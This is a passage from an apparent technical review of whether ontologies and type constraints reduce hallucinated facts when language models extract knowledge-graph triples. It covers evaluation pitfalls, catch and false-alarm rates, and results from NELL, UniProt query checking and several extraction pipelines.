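The percentages would be higher if the unit were the whole triple, because one bad element makes the whole triple wrong. The four hallucinated elements were two relations, one subject and one object, so they belong to two to four of the 32 triples (6% to 13%). If distortions are counted too, six to ten triples had a serious error (19% to 31%). Counting elements can greatly understate how many facts are invented. In (Halden Shipping Company, has its seat in, Port Ellis), both names are on the page and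 only the relation is invented. If every triple in a graph were invented this way, the hallucination rate by element would be 33%.

The sample is also small. None of the 32 triples from successful checks was found to be hallucinated, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. A failed check means the graph did not support a fact from the article, often because something was missing, so the failed group is not a sample of the system's worst triples.

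*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a larger count, which classifies 6,014 triples that a research agent extracted from its evidence. Of these, 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% had no grounding and 0.27% had a distorted direction or meaning. One triple listed the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in the media as a cause of legal barriers, when the causality ran the other way. In both studies, outright invention made up only about a quarter of the errors or less. A string check could catch some of these inventions, but it would miss a reversed cause, since both names are in the text.

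Abolhasani and colleagues credit the low rate to TRACE-KG's design, which ties each extraction to a short passage and checks every later edit. They tested how removing components affected retrieval, but not how it affected hallucination. TRACE-KG has no fixed ontology, so its low rate cannot be evidence that a fixed ontology reduces hallucination.

### Errors in the count itself

String matching overcounts fabrications whenever a model rewrites a name. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* that strict matching flagged 65.2% of subjects in one annual report, but a second check by a language model reduced this to 1.6%.

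A more careful version has the model quote text that supports each triple, then searches the document for the quotation. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports such a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the quotation must be at least 80% similar to the document's text, 7.74% of triples count as hallucinations, and at 70%, 6.14% do. Excluding passages that explain tables and figures lowers these rates to 1.44% and 0.63%. The result therefore depends heavily on how well a program converted the PDF into text.

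Quotation checks can also undercount fabricated facts, because a genuine quotation may not support the triple attached to it. For example, the full sentence about Anna Keller would match perfectly if it were quoted as evidence for the Halden company's seat. *FIRME* (2026), a system for investor documents, checks quotations and names, but according to its description, these checks do not separately assess whether the text entails the relation or its direction.

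A language model can judge the relation, but it tends to miss plausible additions. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, studied models that turn small graphs into sentences, the reverse of extraction. Human annotators checked two systems' outputs for 110 graphs. One model judge caught all ten contradictions and corrupted names, and the other caught eight. The two judges flagged one of the twelve additions that sounded plausible but were not in the graph.

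Even similar totals can hide disagreement about which outputs are unfaithful. For the newer system, the annotators found nine unfaithful outputs and one judge flagged six, but only one output was on both lists. The judges had their reasoning mode switched off and had to find an addition within a longer text. Judges may do better on extraction, where they usually check one triple at a time. But the errors missed here are of the same kind as the Halden company's seat.

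Judges also have trouble distinguishing a text that contradicts a claim from one that does not mention it. *Ji's survey* calls a contradicted claim an intrinsic hallucination and an unmentioned one an extrinsic hallucination. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert reviewed a judge's verdicts on 99 claims from an encyclopedia written by a model. The judge had called 33 claims refuted, while the expert called 24 refuted.

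Checking whether a fact is true, rather than whether a given document supports it, requires finding evidence. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compares three judge models on facts that a model had recalled without a document. Llama-4-Scout, which searched the web with fixed queries, labeled 19.9% of the triples false. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, labeled 1.7% and 1.4% false and put many more in a "plausible" category. All three labeled a similar share true, so most of the difference in the false rate came from how they treated facts they could not confirm.

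Human reviewers are the usual standard, but they disagree too. In that study, two annotators agreed on 90 of 100 triples. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims from AI search answers, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one of the two had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule on overstatement more strictly. Some of this disagreement arises because reviewers must answer yes or no about a triple that is partly right. *TripleGrader* (2026) describes a platform where reviewers can give grades instead, for example from 0 to 10, with a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones.

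Reviewers can also miss errors. A historian who already knows where the Halden company had its office may not notice that the page doesn't give the address. Priyanka and colleagues treat their judges' detection rates as upper limits, because errors that both the annotators and the judges overlooked were not counted.

A practical compromise is to have a model judge every triple, have people review a sample of its verdicts, and use that sample to correct the total error count. Huang and colleagues report the figures needed for this correction but do not apply it to their scores. Three reviewers examined 191 of their judge's verdicts on extracted triples and agreed with 154. Their percentages imply that the judge had accepted 105 triples, of which the reviewers rejected 13, and had rejected 86, of which the reviewers accepted 24. The judge therefore counted 86 errors in this sample, while the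 reviewers counted 75.

For a more accurate system, the same judge would count too few errors. It accepted 84.6% of the triples from Huang and colleagues' best model, averaged over five collections of reports, which suggests an error rate of 15.4%. If the judge was wrong as often as in the sample, the corrected rate is about 22%. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when it rejects about 31% of triples. The correction is rough because the sample mixed several systems and the reviewers saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. Comparing a pipeline with and without an ontology would require a separate human-reviewed sample for each version, because the ontology changes which triples reach the judge.

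## How many false facts a type constraint can exclude

The usual argument that an ontology guards against hallucination is that it limits which triples can enter the database and excludes some fabricated ones, so fewer fabricated triples enter. Both premises hold for almost any ontology that a pipeline enforces, but they do not establish how many fabricated triples the ontology excludes, or how many correct ones it also excludes.

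### Counting the permitted triples

The Chilean ontology is small enough to count. The expert's list for the Lonquén texts has 51 individuals, 38 events, 16 locations and 16 organisations, or 121 entities. They form 121 × 120 = 14,520 ordered pairs of distinct entities. With seven relations to choose from, there are 7 × 14,520 = 101,640 possible triples. The rules that Díaz and colleagues set for subjects and objects permit these:

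| Relation | Calculation | Permitted triples |
|---|---|---|
| Individual is related to Organisation | 51 × 16 | 816 |
| Individual is related to Event | 51 × 38 | 1,938 |
| Organisation was present at Location | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Organisation is part of Organisation | 16 × 15 | 240 |
| Organisation is related to Event | 16 × 38 | 608 |
| Event occurs at Location | 38 × 16 | 608 |
| Location is contained in Location | 16 × 15 | 240 |
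| All | | 4,706 |

The ontology therefore excludes 95.4% of the possible triples. Many of these are absurd, such as a village that is part of a man. Others connect two entities by the wrong relation or in the wrong direction. For example, a man and a regiment can form 14 triples, one for each relation in each direction. The ontology allows only one of them, but that triple can still link the man to the wrong regiment.

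The ontology excludes a smaller share of pairs than of triples. The 121 entities form 7,260 unordered pairs, and 4,466 of these (62%) have at least one permitted relation. The ontology rules out links only between two individuals, between two events, or between an individual and a location. Some of those links would be true. For instance, the Lonquén texts mention the spouses of detained people, but the ontology has no relation for marriage.

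Most of the permitted triples are also false. The full archive has about two relations per entity. At that rate, the Lonquén texts would support about 242 of the 4,706 permitted triples, leaving about 4,460 unsupported. A program that picked at random from all 101,640 triples would be wrong 99.8% of the time, and picking only from the permitted ones would lower that to 94.9%.

### Which false triples a model writes

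Excluding 95% of the possibilities would remove about 95% of the errors only if the model chose its false triples at random. What matters is how often it writes each one. If q(t) is the expected number of times that the model writes the false triple t, then

share of errors excluded = (sum of q(t) over ill-typed false triples) / (sum of q(t) over all false triples)

Suppose a model writes 50 false triples about Lonquén. Of these, 45 link a person to the wrong event or organisation, and five break a type rule. The ontology removes those five, or 10% of the errors.

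Most errors are likely to be well typed, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and people seldom write that a town works for a shipping company. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) contains an early sign that models are sensitive to type. It describes tests that replaced the answer in a passage with a substitute of another type. Models adopted the substitute more often when one kind of name replaced another than when a date or number replaced a name. If the substitute was implausible, a model might instead give an answer that was not in the passage.

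Some fabrications satisfy the type rules, so a type constraint can't exclude them. Ringwald and colleagues (2025), in *Kastor*, trained small models to extract facts such as birth years from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of their error categories is a value that fits the property's range but that the text neither states nor implies. Another is a plausible completion, such as a full date of birth where the text supports only the year. A separate category covers completions that break the range, such as a date with a day above 31. Their later models produced plausible completions more often than values invented outright.

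Some extraction errors do break type rules. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) gives typical mistakes from a manual review of 50 errors. In one, a model listed Salzburg as a notable work of Mozart instead of his birthplace, which a range rule would reject. In another, it reversed the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it. Type rules would allow this because both entities are places. In a third, it gave Rhône, a French department, as the country of Lyon. Type rules would reject this only if the ontology distinguishes countries from other places. There seems to be no published count of how many extraction errors by language models break type rules.

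Without the ontology step, only 15.2% of Chepurova and colleagues' triples conformed to Wikidata's rules. This doesn't show that such errors are common, because the check also requires the relation and both types to exist in Wikidata's ontology. A true triple with the relation "was a clerk at" would fail, so a low conformance rate can come from free wording as well as from nonsense.

### The share of wrong facts after a check

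Now suppose that a pipeline checks its finished facts and deletes the ones that the check flags. Three numbers determine the result:

- p is the share of facts that are wrong before the check.
- c, the catch rate, is the share of wrong facts that the check flags.
- a, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct facts that it flags.

"Wrong" can mean either false or unsupported, as long as it means the same thing in all three. Of N facts, pN are wrong, and pN(1 − c) of those survive. Another (1 − p)N are correct, and (1 − p)N(1 − a) of those survive. Dividing the surviving wrong facts by all survivors gives

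share wrong after the check = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The check multiplies the ratio of wrong facts to correct ones by (1 − c)/(1 − a), whatever p is. The share of wrong facts therefore falls only if the catch rate c exceeds the false-alarm rate a. If the two are equal, the check works like random deletion, which removes wrong facts without lowering their share.

An ideal ontology never flags a correct fact (a = 0), so its catch rate is the share of errors that are ill-typed. If that share is 10%, as in the Lonquén illustration, a database with 10% wrong facts ends up with 9.1%. To reach 5%, the check would have to flag 53% of the errors.

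### Type checking before language models

Some systems have had catch rates well above that. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, to collect facts from the web continuously. In *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009) measured the effect of type checking on NELL's forerunner. They gave that program an ontology of companies and sports, with a few examples of each category and relation. The program searched 200 million web pages for phrases that occurred with the examples, such as "mayor of", then used the phrases to find new examples, and those examples to find more phrases.

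A well-known weakness of this method is that one wrong example leads to bad phrases, which lead to more wrong examples. One remedy was type checking: the program accepted two names as a "headquartered in" pair only if it had classified the first as a company and the second as a city. The researchers ran the program for 15 rounds with and without this rule. A judge then marked samples of 30 facts per relation without knowing which run each fact came from. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

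| Average per relation | With type checking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84% | 42% |
| Facts accepted | 191 | 458 |
| Correct facts (estimate) | 160 | 192 |
| Wrong facts (estimate) | 31 | 266 |

Type checking removed about 88% of the wrong facts and 17% of the correct ones. These figures are rough because they combine averages over 14 relations and because type checking also changed what the program learned in later rounds. Still, the effect is large and supports the usual argument for type constraints.

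The benefit of type checking varied with the relation. For athletes and the teams they play for, every sampled fact was correct with type checking and none was correct without it. For one company acquiring another, precision rose only from 47% to 70%. Two companies can appear together because they compete or share an owner, and a type constraint cannot distinguish those cases from an acquisition. Precision for companies' headquarters rose from 7% to 70%, but three in ten of those facts were still wrong.

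Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, kept type checking in NELL. In 67 days the program accepted 242,453 facts, with an estimated precision of 74%. Precision fell from 90% to 71% to 57% in samples from three successive periods. About 95% of the facts assigned a name to a category. Type checking relies on these assignments, and some of them were wrong. NELL listed "persistent cookies" as a baked good because it had learned the phrase "are enabled in" from web pages about browser cookies. It also recorded Dublin Airport as a city in Ireland. Other errors involved no confusion of types. For example, NELL recorded that Southwest Airlines had offices in San Diego, which the judges marked as wrong because the airline had no official corporate office there.

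Type checking probably helped the 2009 program so much because the program otherwise relied on counts of which phrases occur with which names. Without the type rule, little prevented it from pairing an athlete with something that was not a team. A current language model has already learned such distinctions from its training text. If it makes fewer of these errors, a type check has fewer to remove.

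### Checking the answers of current models

In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), Allemang and Sequeda, who worked at the data company data.world, had GPT-4 translate business questions into SPARQL, a language for searching knowledge graphs. A program checked each query against the ontology. For example, if GPT-4 wrote that an agent "is sold by" a policy, the program reported that the subject should be a policy, and GPT-4 tried again, up to three times. Accuracy rose from 54% to 73%, and in another 8% of cases the system answered "I don't know."

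Reversed relations were a common error in their earlier tests, and a type check is good at finding those. But a gain in accuracy doesn't show how often the program flagged a correct query. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured catches and false alarms separately, with newer models.

The researchers used part of UniProt, a public database of proteins, and registered their main comparisons before running any test question. The correct answer to every question was known in advance. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each answered 210 questions three times. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the program could check.

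The researchers compared ontologies from three sources. UniProt's experts wrote the curated one. A program derived a second from the data by listing which types each property joins and keeping patterns that occur at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote others from a summary of the data. For some of these, the researchers replaced the names in the summary with meaningless codes to make it harder for the model to rely on its memory of UniProt's published ontology.

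They illustrate the possible outcomes with an invented ontology and the city of Dublin. The check rightly flags a query for Dublin's date of birth, because the ontology's rules allow only people to have birth dates. It also flags a correct query for Dublin's population, because the ontology does not list "population". If the question is who founded Dublin, a query for people born there is wrong but passes the check, because all its types fit.

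On the models' real answers, the rates were as follows. The last column applies the formula to a database with 10% wrong facts.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share wrong after deletion, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology, all rules | 18.9% | 16.8% | 9.8% |
| Curated ontology, only class, domain and range rules | 8.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 9.6% |
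| Ontologies written by Claude from coded names | 5.0% | 1.8% | 9.7% |
| Language model as judge, without an ontology | 40.3% | 16.2% | 7.3% |

In the first row, for every 1,000 facts, the check deletes 19 of the 100 wrong ones and 151 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 81 wrong facts among 830, or 9.8%, barely below the original 10%. The database loses about eight correct facts for each wrong one. The curated ontology's false-alarm rate is almost the same as that of type checking in 2009, but its catch rate is less than a quarter as high.

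The type constraints alone flagged a slightly higher percentage of correct answers than of wrong ones. The difference is within the margin of error, so these constraints were about as useful as flagging answers at random. The full set of curated rules was hardly better. 17.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 15.5% of all answers, and the interval for that difference runs from −2.3 to +6.3 points.

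Two results were more favourable to ontologies. Claude also wrote three ontologies from a summary with the real names, and one of them flagged 43.4% of the wrong answers and 24.3% of the correct ones. By the formula, that would reduce an error rate of 10% to 7.7%. The other two flagged fewer than 9% of the wrong answers, so a developer could not count on getting the good one. The second result came from 170 harder UniProt questions that people had written, of which Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% correctly. The curated check beat random flagging by 8.7 points on these questions, but not on similar questions about Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions.

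### Planted errors

The researchers also planted errors in correct queries, which let them test each kind of error separately. The altered queries gave a different answer in 9,753 cases, and 3,630 correct queries served as a control.

| Planted error | Curated | Derived from data | Written by Claude, coded names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap for an item of a different type | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Swap of a value for another of the same type | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
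| Change of meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct queries flagged | 15.0% | 9.7% | 1.2–1.3% |

A change of meaning might replace a minimum with a maximum, or a count of all results with a count of distinct ones. The types stay the same, so a check against these ontologies cannot detect the change. A model that judged the answers with access to the question flagged all 41 changes of meaning it was shown.

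The ontologies did much better on swaps between types, but checking for empty results would have found most of those too, because about 80% of the type-swapped queries returned nothing. Flagging every empty result caught 79% of all the planted errors, including many invented identifiers, and raised no false alarms. The comparison between ontologies also favours the one derived from the data, because Orzechowski and colleagues used the same data patterns to decide which swaps to plant.

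The curated ontology caught 60.1% of the planted errors but 18.9% of the models' own mistakes. Flagging empty results caught only 2.5% of the models' mistakes, since nearly all the wrong answers looked plausible. Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers from four databases that no check had flagged. In most cases where they agreed on the error, the model had followed the wrong path through the graph or applied the wrong filter. They judged that checking against even a correct ontology could have flagged almost none of these answers.

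These rates come from database queries, so they are not estimates for extracted triples. An extraction pipeline with a fixed list of relations would avoid many of the false alarms over unlisted terms. But its model usually assigns the entity types too, and a wrong type can let an ill-typed triple pass the check. The result for same-type swaps should carry over, because a type constraint can't distinguish between entities of the same type. If a model places the Halden Shipping Company's headquarters in the wrong town, the object is still a place, so the triple passes.

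### Why the check flagged correct answers

The false alarms depend partly on how a program interprets an ontology. Suppose the port archive lists Anna Keller as a Speaker, and the program has no rule that speakers are people. The archive also contains the true triple (Anna Keller, works for, Halden Shipping Company), and the subject of "works for" must be a Person.

Under an open-world reading, a missing statement may still be true. This is the standard reading for OWL, a widely used language for writing ontologies. An open-world program uses the rule to infer that Keller is a person as well as a speaker, and reports no error. It would accept Port Ellis as an employee in the same way, unless the ontology also stated that no place is a person.

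Under a closed-world reading, the program treats anything missing from the data as false. It rejects Port Ellis, but also Anna Keller, because the data do not list her as a person. Anyone who uses an ontology as a filter needs some version of this reading. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that their program treats two types as incompatible unless one is a subtype of the other, which OWL does not guarantee.

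Orzechowski and colleagues also used a closed-world reading, and two annotators examined 32 of the resulting false alarms from the four public graphs. They agreed on the cause in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the data used a term that the ontology did not list, and in the other 11 the cause was the closed-world reading. Rules about classes alone flagged 0.6% of correct answers. Adding domains and ranges raised this to 8.8%, and requiring the ontology to list every term raised it to 16.8%.

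Published ontologies often don't match their own data. UniProt's ontology defines one property as a decimal number, although all 139 of its values are whole numbers. Rhea's omits four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in its data. On a private graph of nearly a billion triples, the curated check flagged 56% to 73% of the correct answers from six models, mostly because the names in the data differed from those in the ontology. After an expert spent three hours matching the names, the check flagged 70% to 85%.

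In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) tested type checks on 1,243 triples from DBpedia, a database that programs extract from Wikipedia. Two annotators had marked 235 of the triples (19%) as invalid. The checks compared the declared types of each triple's subject and object with the types its property expects. Deleting only triples with a type mismatch reduced the invalid share to 10%, but also removed 12% of the valid triples. A stricter check, which also deleted every triple with a missing type or an undefined rule, reduced the invalid share to 2% but removed 51% of the valid triples.

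Correcting the definitions recovered part of that loss. DBpedia defined academic discipline as a property of academic journals only, so the triple linking Albert Einstein to physics failed. After the researchers fixed this and other definitions, the strict filter lost 27% of the valid triples, and the invalid share stayed at about 2%.

These results are much better than those for UniProt, mainly because the annotators marked a triple as valid if it made sense, even if it was inaccurate. A triple that gave Baghdad as a physician's occupation was invalid, but one that gave a physician the wrong city of birth would have been valid. The filter is therefore good at removing nonsense from DBpedia, but the study did not measure how many false facts remained.

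### Retrying instead of deleting

In the UniProt study, a flag led to one retry, not to deletion. This changes the calculation. Let f be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry fixes, and k the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. All the answers stay in the database, so

share wrong after the retry = p(1 − cf) + (1 − p)ak

With the curated ontology, the retry fixed 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled 1.0% of the flagged correct ones. If 10% of answers are wrong at first, the retry lowers that to 9.6%. This is slightly better than deletion, and it doesn't delete any correct facts. The actual change in accuracy for individual models ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.0.

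With the language-model judge, by contrast, deleting the flagged answers would have improved the results more than with any other check in the table, but retrying them fixed 40 wrong answers and spoiled 83 correct ones. The models apparently changed correct answers too readily when the judge gave a reason for doubting them.

Many extraction pipelines put an ontology in the prompt and then check the output against the same ontology. The UniProt results suggest that this makes the check less effective. When the models had the curated ontology in their prompts, the curated check's catch rate was 14.3 points lower than when they had the ontology derived from the data. This was because more of their mistakes fitted the curated ontology. The models did not make fewer mistakes overall, since their accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

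Some extraction pipelines retry until the check finds no more violations. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes one that extracts facts about models that simulate atoms. Its rules cover completeness as well as types, so a missing fact also counts as a violation. In one case, a language model received the list of violations and the original sources, and added the missing triple. The next check confirmed that the violation was gone. This showed that the graph now followed the rules, but not that the sources supported the new triple.

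## Experiments on ontologies and source checks in extraction

Developers of extraction systems often take the benefit of an ontology for granted. *TextMineX* (2025) describes a system that uses an ontology to "reduce hallucinations" when extracting information from documents on landmine clearance. According to *Data Overdose?* (2025), an ontology "minimises the risk of extracting false relations", although it also excludes relations that aren't listed in it.

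The experiments described here are all from 2025 and 2026, and none of them both removes the ontology and checks the triples against the source. Some remove the ontology but score the graph on question answering. Others check whether the source supports the triples, but use an ontology in every run or in none.

### Runs with and without an ontology

Chepurova and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they switched off only the ontology step of their pipeline. Conformance to the ontology collapsed, but the graph contained the answers to test questions about as often as before. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer questions from the graph alone, it scored an F1 of 55.9 with the ontology step and 48.8 without it on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several linked facts. F1 here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one.

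Chepurova and colleagues use such scores as a stand-in for factual correctness, reasoning that bad triples get in the way of right answers. But the scores are a weak measure of fabrication, because an invented triple lowers them only if a question involves it, and a true fact that the model recalled from training could even raise them. The answers were in the graph about equally often with or without the ontology step, so the step probably made them easier to find by giving the same relation the same name everywhere. Merging different names for the same entity also helped a great deal. With neither step, the score was 36.9.

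*Better Later Than Sooner* (Loconte, Hospedales and Cornelio, 2026) compared several ways of building a graph from the paragraphs of HotpotQA, a similar set of questions. These included KGGen, an earlier system that uses no ontology; a method that puts Wikidata's rules in the prompt; and Wikontic, Chepurova and colleagues' pipeline. In the paper's own system, OAK, the model extracts triples freely. A program then replaces each type and relation with the closest one in Wikidata, using a language model to choose only when several are about equally close. An optional last stage, MEND, corrects triples that still break the rules.

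| Method | Qwen3-30B: triples | Valid | Answer F1 | GPT-OSS-120B: triples | Valid | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGGen (no ontology) | 155,391 | – | 48.7 | 128,163 | – | 48.5 |
| Ontology in the prompt | 173,942 | 79.4% | 55.6 | 67,197 | 97.9% | 41.8 |
| Wikontic | 117,891 | 77.4% | 57.7 | 110,109 | 99.0% | 50.4 |
| OAK | 127,763 | 63.4% | 58.6 | 113,843 | 67.9% | 57.8 |
| OAK with MEND | 127,108 | 96.8% | 56.4 | 112,737 | 98.4% | 56.8 |

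Including an ontology in the prompt had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, extracted only about half as many triples as with KGGen. Almost all of them conformed to the ontology's rules, but the resulting graph produced the worst answers in the table. Qwen3-30B extracted more triples than with any other method, but many repeated the same fact under slightly different relations. Someone comparing only the share of valid triples would have preferred the GPT-OSS-120B result, despite its large loss of content.

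Graphs with a higher share of valid triples did not generally produce better answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, a third of OAK's triples broke the rules, yet its graph led to better answers than Wikontic's, in which 99% were valid. Adding MEND lowered the answer score by one to two points for both models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

The answer scores also depend on what the model remembers. With no documents and no graph, GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.1 on HotpotQA, which is higher than its score with the graph built from an ontology in the prompt and not much lower than its score with KGGen's graph. A model that can answer nearly half the questions from memory can also fill in a graph from memory, and these scores would not show whether it had done so.

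MEND's repairs are meant to make triples valid, and only some of them also correct a factual mistake. A program first swaps the subject and object wherever this alone fixes the violation. For the remaining violations, a language model can swap them, replace the relation, or add a type to the subject or object. In one example, a triple gives Penguin Books as the "distribution format" of *Animal Farm*, perhaps because the publisher's name contains the word "Books". Replacing the relation with "publisher" makes the triple both valid and true. Another triple correctly names George Orwell as the author of *Animal Farm*, but breaks a rule because the model had labelled the novel a "written work" and the relation requires a "book". Adding the missing type makes this triple valid without changing the fact it states.

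With Qwen3-30B, about 46,800 of OAK's triples broke the rules before MEND and about 4,100 did afterwards. The total number of triples fell by only 655, so MEND made triples valid almost entirely by rewriting or relabelling them. For example, it could repair (Anna Keller, works for, Port Ellis) by labelling Port Ellis an Organisation. The prompt includes the source passage, and the model may decline if every repair would produce an unsupported fact. But Loconte and colleagues measured validity and answers, not how many of the repaired triples match the text.

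The GRID experiments of Huang and colleagues come closer to the right measurement, because their judge checks each triple against the article. They compared GRID with other systems using the same small model, Qwen3-4B, but did not test GRID without its ontology of cyberattacks. Before the model received any extra training, GRID's pipeline had an average precision of 74.0% and a recall of 27.2%. GraphRAG, a general-purpose tool that does not use GRID's ontology, had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 24.7%. Correcting both precision figures for the judge's known errors would narrow the gap from about 12 points to about 7, assuming the judge errs equally often on both systems.

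The two pipelines differ in much more than the ontology, so this gap does not mean that the ontology caused unsupported triples. But a detailed ontology in the prompt did not give the untrained model higher precision either. Several other systems in the comparison used the same model and had precisions between 35% and 86%, so the design of the rest of the pipeline evidently matters a great deal.

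### Changing the ontology instead of removing it

Experiments more often vary how an ontology is presented to the model than compare extraction with and without one. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text*, Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues (2026) used 80 incident reports from RTE, the operator of the French electricity grid, which experts had annotated with 16 entity types and 21 relations. The baseline prompt listed these types by name. A second prompt also described each type and the entities that each relation connects.

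The descriptions helped. For Gemma3, a model with 27 billion parameters, entity F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.57 when both the type and the exact boundaries had to match the experts' annotation, and F1 for classifying relations rose from 0.51 to 0.70. The descriptions reduced ambiguity, for example between a substation and the town it is named after. Both prompts listed the types, so this is evidence that explaining an ontology well helps, but it doesn't test whether having one does. The choice of model made a bigger difference, with entity F1 under the baseline prompt ranging from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.49 for Mistral Small 3.2.

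Finding entities and relations together was much harder. The best F1 for complete triples was 0.26, while a version that first found the entities and then classified the relations reached 0.23. That is about what Gemma3's separate scores would suggest, since a triple needs two correct entities and a correct relation, and 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.70 = 0.23. Many of the failures are probably not invented facts, because an entity with one word too many also counts as wrong, and so does every triple that contains it.

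Wesslund and colleagues compared two ontologies for annual reports. They wrote one by hand from Volvo's report and used it for both Volvo and Elekta, a maker of medical equipment. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the types and relations needed for each report. Two models then extracted triples under each ontology. The table gives the share of triples with a permitted relation, followed by the shares whose subject or object is not in the text.

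| Model and report | Hand-made: conforming | Subject missing | Object missing | Induced: conforming | Subject missing | Object missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Volvo | 100% | 1.6% | 0.24% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Elekta | 100% | 1.9% | 0.34% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Volvo | 92.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Elekta | 89.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.28% |

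The induced ontology did better in every row. Stricter adherence to the ontology can't explain this for Gemini, because its conformance was already 100%. Wesslund and colleagues think the induced ontology helped because it is smaller and fits the document, which leaves fewer similar relations to confuse. That is plausible, but they did not measure recall, and a smaller ontology may have led the models to attempt fewer difficult triples. They also did not test the models without an ontology.

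These low rates depend on the model judge that reviews the names string matching cannot find. For Gemini on the Volvo report with the hand-made ontology, the judge reduced the apparent hallucination rate from 65.2% to 1.6% for subjects and from 22.5% to 0.24% for objects. Many of the false alarms arose because the extraction model had replaced a pronoun or an implied subject with the company's name.

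Wesslund and colleagues reviewed ten of the judge's decisions by hand and found all ten correct. With a sample this small, the judge could still be wrong in up to about a quarter of cases, which would leave roughly one subject in six invented. The true figure is probably much lower, but reviewing a hundred decisions would have settled the question. The study also shares two weaknesses with the *Text2KGBench* measures it builds on. It checks names one at a time, and it checks relations only against the ontology's list.

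Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, ran 168 combinations of models and prompts on 111 passages about materials for fusion reactors. Every prompt contained the ontology, but the prompts differed in the ontology's format, the detail of the instructions and whether they included worked examples. A passage counted as a success if the changes needed to make the extracted graph match the experts' graph amounted to at most 10% of the maximum possible. The best combination succeeded on 45.9% of passages with worked examples in the prompt, but on only 15.3% without them.

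Even 15.3% overstates what the ontology alone achieved. Fourteen of the 111 passages were irrelevant, so the right answer for them was an empty graph. A program that always returned an empty graph would presumably succeed on 12.6% of the passages, and the two GPT-OSS models scored exactly that in most of their runs without examples. The ontology's description of the types was apparently not enough for these models to build the graph that the experts wanted. The score does not separately measure how much they invented, because it combines inventions and omissions.

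### High precision without a fixed schema

*AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported few unsupported triples from a system that starts without a schema, which suggests that a fixed list of types isn't necessary to prevent invention. Llama 3 8B extracts links between entities, between events, and between events and entities, and a language model later groups all of these under general concepts. The system built graphs from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and web pages, and the largest graph has 5.9 billion edges.

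To measure accuracy, Bai and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, a text and the triples extracted from it, and had it list the incorrect triples and the missing facts. Across the three kinds of link and three collections, precision ranged from 95.65% to 100% and recall from 84.6% to 94.3%. Precision was lowest for links between entities on web pages. At that rate, about 18 million of the 414 million such links in the web graph would be wrong.

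The true error rate is likely to be higher, because model judges tend to miss plausible additions, as Priyanka and colleagues found in their study of text generation. There was also no run with a fixed ontology for comparison. Still, open extraction might stay close to the text because the model can copy relations from the page, as in (Anna Keller, was a clerk at, Halden Shipping Company). A model restricted to five relations has to map "was a clerk at" to "works for", which is easy in this case but harder for some other relations.

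The same model looks far less accurate under other measures. In *Echo-LLM*, Dalal and McGinty (2025) compared Llama 3 8B's open triples for 35 research abstracts with triples written by experts. Precision was 47%, even with small differences in wording allowed. On CaRB, a benchmark of sentences with crowdsourced reference triples, it was 64.5%. Without any schema, then, the model's precision ranged from 47% to more than 95%, depending on the texts and on what counted as correct. In both of these comparisons, a triple that the text supports still counts as an error if the reference list omits it or phrases it too differently. It doesn't in Bai and colleagues' evaluation, so their figures can't be compared with an ontology-based system's score on a reference list to decide which approach invents less.

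### How a source check works

A source check tests each extracted fact against the passage it came from, and can be used with or without an ontology. Two common designs compare the extracted triple with the text, one using a quotation and the other an entailment test. A third design, agreement between prompts, compares the model's answers with each other, so it counts as a source check only when combined with one of the first two.

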